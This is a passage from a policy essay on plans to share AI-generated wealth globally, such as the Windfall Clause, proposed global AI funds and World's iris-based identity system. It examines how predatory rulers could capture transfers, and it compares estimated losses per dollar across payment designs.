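A correct diagnosis helps much less when the patient can't get the medicine. If a clinic has drugs for only 30 of every 100 children with malaria, better diagnosis can keep it from wasting doses on other illnesses, but the other 70 children will still go without the drugs. An AI doctor also couldn't have released the imported medicine that Taliban officials reportedly held until it expired.

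AI services also cannot provide food, electricity or safety. Nutrition advice from a chatbot would not have helped families in besieged El Fasher who were reduced to eating animal feed. People need electricity to charge the phones they use to reach AI services. A girl whom the Taliban bar from school may learn algebra at home but not be allowed to use it in a job. AI services are therefore a poor substitute for income, but they could make a small income go further if people can buy what the advice recommends.

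### Klinova's case for AI built for poor countries

Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development needs at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, thinks that access to rich countries' AI won't be enough. Cheap technology such as smartphones has already reached many villages where people still live in houses with dirt floors and no sanitation. She thinks sharing AI wealth may be necessary, but that it depends on powerful people continuing to share.

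Klinova proposes investing in "pro-development AI", systems that people in poorer countries help design for their own problems. Even if a drug-discovery system could find treatments for any disease, companies would have little reason to use it on diseases that mainly affect the poor. Similarly, tools built for office workers may do little to raise productivity in informal work, such as street trading and repairs, which employs much of the labour force in poorer countries. Klinova expects most pro-development systems to be narrow. She also wants new tests of whether they solve the problems they were designed for, since a high score on a general benchmark may not show that a system helps a street trader.

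The obstacles she lists include high access fees, weak support for local languages, restrictions on which countries firms serve, and a lack of data and computing power. Money and better coordination could reduce most of these. Narrow systems also suit places with poor internet connections, because a small model may run on a phone.

The proposal is less convincing under a predatory elite. Klinova wants communities to design and own the systems, but a ruler who fears independent organisations may insist that his ministry be the partner instead. She notes that redistribution needs to protect people's political power once their labour matters less, but doesn't explain how AI services would survive a hostile government. A new malaria drug would probably have the best chance of reaching people, because researchers can develop it abroad and a ruler has the same reasons to admit it as to admit vaccines.

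### The ruler can use AI too

The main political objection is that the same technology helps rulers watch and control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. China's police are unusually well organised, so a militia might gain less from this technology. But language models could also read large numbers of intercepted messages, which once took many trained officers.

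Communications networks can also benefit predatory rulers. The United States says that Iran's military used Starlink in attacks on American forces, according to iefimerida's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). If that is right, Iran's rulers benefited from a service they punish their own people for using.

This objection is weaker against health and teaching services than against AI in general. A ruler can already download an open-weight model for his police, so withholding a tutor from children would do little to keep AI from them. But the service adds to his power if it collects information he couldn't otherwise get. People ask chatbots about pregnancies, debts and how to leave the country. If the ruler makes them register with a national identity number, or makes the provider store their conversations locally, he can link those questions to names.

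A provider that runs an AI service from abroad can refuse to hand over records and can close accounts it traces to the secret police, but the ruler can block the service. If people run the model on their own devices, the ruler has no central record to seize and no server to block, but the provider can't stop the secret police from using their own copy.

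## How would plans for sharing AI wealth fare under a predatory ruler?

AI services can't replace an income, so most plans for sharing AI wealth would distribute money or shares. A lot of thought has gone into getting the wealth out of AI companies, but much less into getting it past a recipient's ruler. How a plan would fare depends on whom it pays, who holds the assets, whose consent it needs, and where along the way someone could take the money.

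### Plans that would pay only Americans

Two prominent proposals from 2026 would give nothing to people abroad. In one of them, OpenAI suggested in April a public wealth fund, financed partly by AI companies, that would pay its returns directly to American citizens (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and it says that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reported.

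In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

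The same $350 billion, divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, would come to about $43 each. That would still matter to someone living on $3.00 a day, but American politicians have little reason to offer it.

### What the global plans would do

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The amount would depend on the firm's profits as a share of world output:

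| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. That would be $49 each for ten billion people, or about $600 for each of the 811 million who now live in extreme poverty. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of world output.

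The proposals outline three ways to spend the money. A panel of experts could give grants to the projects that would do the most good. A trust could hold the money for everyone alive, in equal shares. Teams of specialists could use AI to work on problems such as disease and pollution.

In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova proposes a global fund that would make regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on such plans. She considers the original Windfall Clause too weak because firms can hide, shift or reinvest their profits, and suggests funding the payments through taxes or shares in AI companies instead. She also wants people to have a legal claim to the money, as in the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, where tribal law protects members' share of casino income.

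Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a Global AI Commons Fund. Its income could come from taxes on AI chips, shares in AI companies, and a levy of 10–15% on the largest AI developers' revenue above $1 billion. Part of the money would go to "every eligible citizen" as an unconditional payment, and the rest would pay for retraining and public services.

Noreena Hertz (2026), who leads AI research at the UCL Policy Lab, proposes paying countries instead. Her International AI Dividend Fund would collect a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies and give the money to the countries hardest hit by automation.

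Two research groups have published broader frameworks. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) summarises a 2025 report from the research organisation GovAI on sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford, 2025) combines redistribution with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

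### Where a ruler could take the money

Hertz's fund would be the easiest to capture, because paying a country usually means paying its government. Her article includes no safeguard against a government keeping the money. She worries that AI's owners will give everyone else an allowance "enough to live on, but not enough to challenge those in power". A president who received her fund's money could give his own people the same kind of allowance, or give them nothing.

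O'Keefe and colleagues take theft by governments more seriously than the other planners do. They suggest putting the money in countries whose governments are unlikely to seize it, and creating several trusts so that the firm can stop paying any that become corrupt. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country, and no country could receive more than a set amount. Outsiders would have a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money.

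Those rules protect the money until it leaves the fund. A predatory ruler can then profit from it without bribing a fund manager, for example by refusing to license a clinic until it hires his nephew. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect beneficiaries to hold trustees to account in court, but that would be little use to a farmer whose government imprisons people for contacting foreigners.

The cap on payments to any one country would limit the damage from a corrupted grant, but it would also limit help to a large country with many poor people. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that projects in every country could receive a fixed amount each year, possibly in proportion to population, to win political support for the fund. A ruler whose country was guaranteed a share would have less reason to fear that the fund would stop paying if he stole from it.

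Yelizarova and Equal Right would pay individuals directly rather than through the national treasury, but neither discusses what a ruler might take from those people afterwards. Yelizarova does expect resistance from governments that don't want to give up sovereignty. Equal Right's phrase "eligible citizen" is also a problem because governments decide who is a citizen. Myanmar, for example, denies citizenship to most Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom its army has driven out in large numbers.

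Clare and colleagues list five obstacles to sharing AI's benefits: the benefits might spread without help, companies and states might refuse to pay, dangerous capabilities might spread too, rivalry between states might get in the way, and recipients might become dependent on the giver. They don't list theft by the recipients' rulers.

The full GovAI report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, explains that countries with leading AI companies could offer benefits in return for diplomatic support. Such deals may be the most likely way to get powerful countries to pay, but they would give those countries a reason to overlook theft by a friendly ruler. The report also warns that the countries offering benefits could break their promises and leave recipients more vulnerable than before.

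The Oxford paper's abstract doesn't mention theft by recipients' rulers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), by Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also co-wrote the Oxford paper, argues that benefit-sharing schemes rarely reduce inequalities of power between countries. It calls for poorer countries to bargain together and gain more control over AI. That would help people whose governments answer to them, but in a country ruled by a predatory elite, it would mostly strengthen that elite.

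People who might receive the money seem more worried about theft than the planners are. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, carried out with the Windfall Trust. When asked about their concerns with an AI wealth fund, 48.7% named corruption, more than any other concern. For a global fund, 67% preferred cash sent straight to people, while 9% preferred government grants or better public services.

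Yet when asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The researchers suspect that people want the services but don't trust their governments to provide them. The sample was young and had reliable internet access, so it probably included very few people living under the worst rulers.

### Could an eye scan replace the ruler's list?

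A fund that pays individuals has to check that each recipient is a real person who hasn't already been paid. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded under the name Worldcoin, does this without a government register. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. The person gets a digital identity only if the code is new, so nobody can get two. World has also given many users its own cryptocurrency.

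Requiring an iris scan from each recipient could remove most ghost beneficiaries, because an official can't supply a scan for someone he made up. But someone has to bring an Orb, World's iris scanner, to each town, and a government can ban it. Kenya suspended World's registrations in August 2023 over concerns about how it handled people's data.

An iris scan also can't prove that the person scanned still controls the account. In 2023 news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for verified accounts. The Congolese fraud against GiveDirectly exploited a similar weakness, with thieves holding the SIM cards of real recipients. A Somali camp owner could take every resident to be scanned and then keep their phones.

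The table compares the global plans and World's identity system.

| Plan | Who is paid | Who holds the assets | Whose consent it needs | Where capture is likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, grants | Aid projects or specialist teams | A fund abroad | AI firms and the recipients' rulers | Licences, hiring and contracts |
| Windfall Clause, trust | Everyone alive | Trusts in safe countries | AI firms, and rulers where payments arrive | Payment firms, or recipients after delivery |
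| Yelizarova's dividend | Individuals, poorest first | A global fund | AI firms or taxing states, and recipients' rulers | Lists, payment firms, or recipients after delivery |
| Hertz's fund | Countries | The fund, then governments | States that collect the levy, and recipient governments | The national treasury |
| Global AI Commons Fund | Eligible citizens and public programmes | A national or global fund | States that tax or take shares, and recipients' rulers | The definition of a citizen, then payment |
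| GovAI and Oxford frameworks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | AI companies and states on both sides | The treasury if governments are paid |
| World's identity system | Whoever controls a verified account | The account holder | Governments that admit the Orb | Bought or confiscated accounts |

### Would shares held abroad be safer?

Trammell and Ho classify plans by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most income after AI replaced most work. People have the least control if they rely on philanthropy. A basic income gives voters some control through the government that pays it. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more control, because the state owns shares and can vote them. Under universal basic capital, each person owns income-earning assets such as shares.

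As an extreme example, Trammell and Ho imagine giving people "kill switches" that could shut down the machines they own. They use it to explain the idea of control and acknowledge that the switches would carry immense risks.

Under a predatory ruler, a national fund may be worse than a basic income, because it gives him the shares as well as the dividends. Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that sovereign wealth funds normally have laws on when and why money can be withdrawn. Chad had such a law for its oil savings, but parliament rewrote it when the president needed money.

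When people hold shares abroad in their own names, the company can pay them dividends without going through the state, and a foreign company that keeps the share register has no duty to obey the ruler. But the ruler can still give orders to the shareholders.

Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of foreign shares (an invented figure). Her government could order everyone to sell their foreign assets, bring the money home and convert it at the central bank, with prison for anyone who refused. At Syria's official exchange rate in March 2021, she would lose about $6,800. Inflation could then wipe out much of the value of the rest, as it did with Iran's cash payments.

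Governments have forced such sales before. During the Second World War, Britain made residents surrender American shares in return for pounds, so that it could sell the shares for dollars and buy supplies. Nazi Germany also demanded foreign securities from its residents. A Swiss commission of historians later described how Swiss banks handed over some customers' holdings on instructions that the customers, who were still within the regime's reach, had signed under pressure.

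Trammell and Ho note that a plan could restrict share sales, and Yelizarova gives another reason to do so. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. If the foreign registrar refused every sale, neither a broker nor the ruler could take the shares themselves.

If share sales were banned, a 50% tax on the woman's dividends would bring the ruler only $200 a year, whereas he could take $10,000 at once, or 25 years of her dividends, if sales were allowed. As in Olson's argument about the cow, a ruler who expects to lose power soon would much rather have the shares than the tax. But the ban would also stop the woman from selling shares to pay for an operation, and she could still promise her future dividends to a moneylender.

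A ruler could fairly easily tax AI dividends that arrived through a licensed payment firm by ordering the firm to deduct a share. If a recipient left the money abroad, officials could make her open the account on her phone and show them the balance. She might still be taxed if she emigrated. Eritrea has demanded 2% of the income of its citizens living abroad and has refused passports and other services to those who don't pay.

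Foreign accounts would be more useful if they could hold a blocked payment until the ruler fell or the recipient left the country. The registrar could also limit withdrawals to a small amount each month, even if she asked for more, so that anyone who threatened her could get only that amount. But an ordinary cash fund could offer the same account and the same limit, and neither plan would help her buy food while her payments were blocked.

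Voting rights create a further danger, because a ruler with 50 million subjects could order them all to vote their shares his way and might gain real influence over an AI company. Non-voting shares would make sense here, though O'Keefe and colleagues suggest them for a different reason, to avoid problems with selling large stakes. Kill switches would be much worse than voting rights, because the ruler could force people to use them.

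Shares look safer than a national fund if nobody can sell or vote them and withdrawals are limited. Shares that people can sell may be less safe than a monthly payment, because a ruler can seize many years of income at once.

### What might be left of each dollar?

The table below uses the formula for net gain to compare three designs, based on the lowest and highest losses from the studies and cases described earlier. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and some entries are assumptions because nobody has measured them.

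| | Payment to the state | Licensed digital payment | Brokered remittance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery cost (*a*) | 0% (assumed) | 6–41% | 5–50% |
| Currency conversion (*x*) | 0% (assumed) | 0–68% | 0% (assumed) |
| Diversion before delivery (*d*) | 7.5–87% | 0.3–13% | 0% (assumed) |
| Post-delivery taxation (*p*) | 0% (assumed) | 0–50% | 0–50% |
| Public spending withdrawn (*w*) | $0–1.14 | $0 (assumed) | $0 (assumed) |
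| **Net gain per dollar, best case** | **$0.93** | **$0.94** | **$0.95** |
| **Net gain per dollar, worst case** | **−$1.01** | **$0.08** | **$0.25** |

The diversion rates for payments to the state come from the offshore deposits study and the Ugandan school grant. The figure for withdrawn spending is the highest estimate for health aid, and later researchers disputed that estimate.

The figures for digital transfers combine the delivery cost from the Afghan experiment, which detected no taxation, with GiveDirectly's losses, Syria's exchange rate and the cut that Somali camp owners take. The remittance fees range from Somalia's to North Korea's. Nobody has measured how much officials take from remittances after they arrive, so the table uses the Somali camp owners' cut.

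The best cases are almost identical, so the choice depends mainly on how bad things could get. A loss of more than a dollar for every dollar sent to the state is probably too pessimistic. If only 13% of public spending reached people in the first place, withdrawing $1.14 of it would cost them about 15 cents. They would gain 13 cents from the transfer, for a net loss of 2 cents, so the transfer would still do no good.

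The worst digital case is also unlikely, because it combines the worst results from several countries. A programme that faced Syria's exchange rate would not necessarily face Somali camp owners too. Without the exchange loss, the net gain would rise from 8 cents to 26 cents.

Payments to the state would probably produce some of their worse results under a predatory ruler. The Afghan experiment gives more hope for digital payments, though it was small and short.

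Brokered remittances look like the best option in the worst case, but they can deliver very little money under rulers as strict as North Korea's. A licensed system could deliver far more, but only until the ruler withdrew the licence. Recipients would then get nothing, yet the net gain per dollar would look unchanged because the payer would keep the unsent money.

### Would there be so much wealth that theft didn't matter?

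A common reply is that AI could make its owners so rich that a tiny part of their wealth would be enough for everyone else, even if most of that part never reached them. On this view, some owners will be at least slightly generous, and saving millions of people might cost them only a negligible share of their wealth.

Suppose a payer wants $1,000 a year to reach each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty. With no losses, this would cost $811 billion a year, or 0.3% of the $268 trillion economy in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. If 90% of the money went missing, delivering the same amount would cost $8.1 trillion, or 3%. If AI then made the economy another ten times larger, the cost would fall back to 0.3%. A rich enough payer could therefore tolerate very high losses, as long as the share lost stayed the same and the owners of the wealth were willing to pay. Hertz doubts they would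 be, because people who have secured a fortune rarely volunteer to share it.

The leakage rate might change. In the offshore deposits study, it rose from about 4% to 15% as the sample narrowed to countries more dependent on aid, though worse government may explain part of the rise. Even so, a larger transfer usually leaves people with more. If leakage started at 7.5%, it would have to rise above 54% for a doubled transfer to leave them with less. The study gives no evidence of so large a rise, but it didn't include any payments as large as a country's whole income.

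Such large payments would give the ruler a much bigger prize. The earlier tax example, with its invented numbers and a single tax rate for aid and wages, illustrates the danger:

| Aid received | Tax rate the ruler prefers | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| 50 | 75% | 56.25 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

In this model, people end up with less as aid grows because the ruler cares less about whether they work. Real rulers can't take everything, and most would leave people enough to survive or to stay quiet. But the example shows that sending more aid can fail even if nobody steals any of it before delivery. More aid could also attract rivals who want to overthrow the ruler and take it themselves.

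A very rich payer might try to buy the ruler's consent instead. A ruler who already had every luxury he wanted might accept a few billion dollars and let the rest of the money reach his people. That could work if he mainly wants to be comfortable, but it would work less well if he wants a stronger army or more territory, as Olson thought many autocrats do. Paying him would also help keep him in power, and other rulers would learn that they could demand the same.

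Money from abroad cannot help people if their ruler lets none of it in, however much is offered. In the years before Saddam Hussein accepted the Oil-for-Food programme, a larger offer would not have helped Iraqis unless it had persuaded him to accept.

Falling prices are a better reason for hope than larger payments. Yelizarova points out that if AI makes goods much cheaper, modest transfers could buy much more. If prices fell 90%, $100 would buy what $1,000 buys now, and the yearly cost of reaching those 811 million people, assuming no money was lost along the way, would fall to $81 billion. A poor person would still find the money worth stealing, but a ruler who had grown rich from automated mines might not bother to send men from house to house for it.

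Local collectors might take a share of people's payments. Somali camp owners take half of even very small payments because they aren't rich themselves, and cheaper goods abroad wouldn't change that unless the owners had a better way to earn a living.

Lower world prices also have to reach local shops. If a sack of flour that used to cost $10 at the port now costs $1, a ruler can add a $9 import tax or give his cousin the only import licence. People then pay the same as before, and the ruler or his cousin keeps the difference. Yelizarova also warns that incomes could fall faster than prices. The things most likely to get cheaper are those that don't pass through a port, such as medical advice over a phone. Land, which displaced Somali families already pay for out of their aid, might not get cheaper at all.
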